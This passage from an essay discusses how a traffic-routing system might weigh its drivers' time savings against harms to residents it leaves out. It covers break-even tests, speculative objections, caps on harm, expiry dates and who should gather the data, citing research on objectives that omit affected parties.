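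Alamdari and colleagues did a similar calculation by hand to find the weights at which their agent changed its behaviour. Their agent had a figure for the harm and they varied the weight on that figure, whereas this test would hold the weight fixed and vary the harm.

Designers would still have to name the affected parties, so the test can't protect people nobody has thought of. An average can also hide a concentrated harm. If only 50 of the 500 homes suffer, perhaps because their bedrooms face the road, each would have to lose 80 minutes a day to reverse the choice. The software should therefore run the test separately for the most exposed homes.

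The system should also test the effect of a day's traffic instead of each car's. When a car saves its driver one minute, the benefit and harm are equal if the harm to each home is equivalent to 0.12 seconds, and nobody can judge whether one passing car does that much harm.

Referrals take time too. If the software considers 10,000 route changes a day and refers 2% of them, someone has to review 200 cases, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each. A company could cut the workload by narrowing the plausible range, but it would then have the same temptation as a regulator who decides which benefits count, so someone other than the company should set the range.

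### What if anyone can name a harm?

A critic could say that all these remedies give everyone a veto. If an effect that nobody can model can be given any amount of weight, opponents can block any action by naming a frightening possibility. For example, residents of a wealthy street could claim that extra traffic might harm their children's development, and they would probably argue this more effectively than tenants on the road that carries the traffic now.

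Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this point. In their model, a machine might take an enormous amount from an omitted party for a tiny gain in its objective, so a designer who guards only against the worst case must switch the machine off immediately and get no benefit from it. In practice, even switching it off may not be safe. Someone could just as easily claim that the old route delays ambulances, so giving unlimited weight to speculative harms would rule out every option.

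Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this result by assuming that the machine takes from omitted parties only when it gains by doing so. A practical counterpart would be to require objectors to explain how the action would cause harm, rather than just say that it could.

Designers could also put an upper bound on the harm. If residents can't give a reason to think that they lose more than 5 minutes per home to the traffic, the software goes ahead, because the break-even point is 8 minutes. As in regulation, such a bound can leave out an unlikely but severe harm.

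An expiry date would limit how long an unproven objection can block an action. Drivers would lose 4,000 hours during a 60-day delay, a large loss if the objection turns out to be baseless. But an expiry date also favours people who can collect evidence quickly. Residents with noise meters and a lawyer might gather evidence in 60 days, while a disease caused by fumes could take years to appear.

Whoever runs a system should usually have to gather the data on the people it affects. A navigation company, for example, already knows how many cars it sends down each street, which residents don't know. If a new route saves drivers $1,000 a day, valuing their time at $15 an hour, a $5,000 survey of residents would cost as much as five days of the benefit. The company might write a survey that plays down the harm, so someone independent should approve the questions. For a programme with few users,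 the same survey might cost more than the benefit.

Someone also has to decide what to do while the data come in. The company could send traffic past the homes on alternate weeks and compare noise, speeds and residents' sleep. This is reasonable for a harm that stops when the traffic does, although the residents have to endure it during the trial. If the route required cutting down a row of old trees, the company could not undo a trial, so it should collect its evidence before cutting them.
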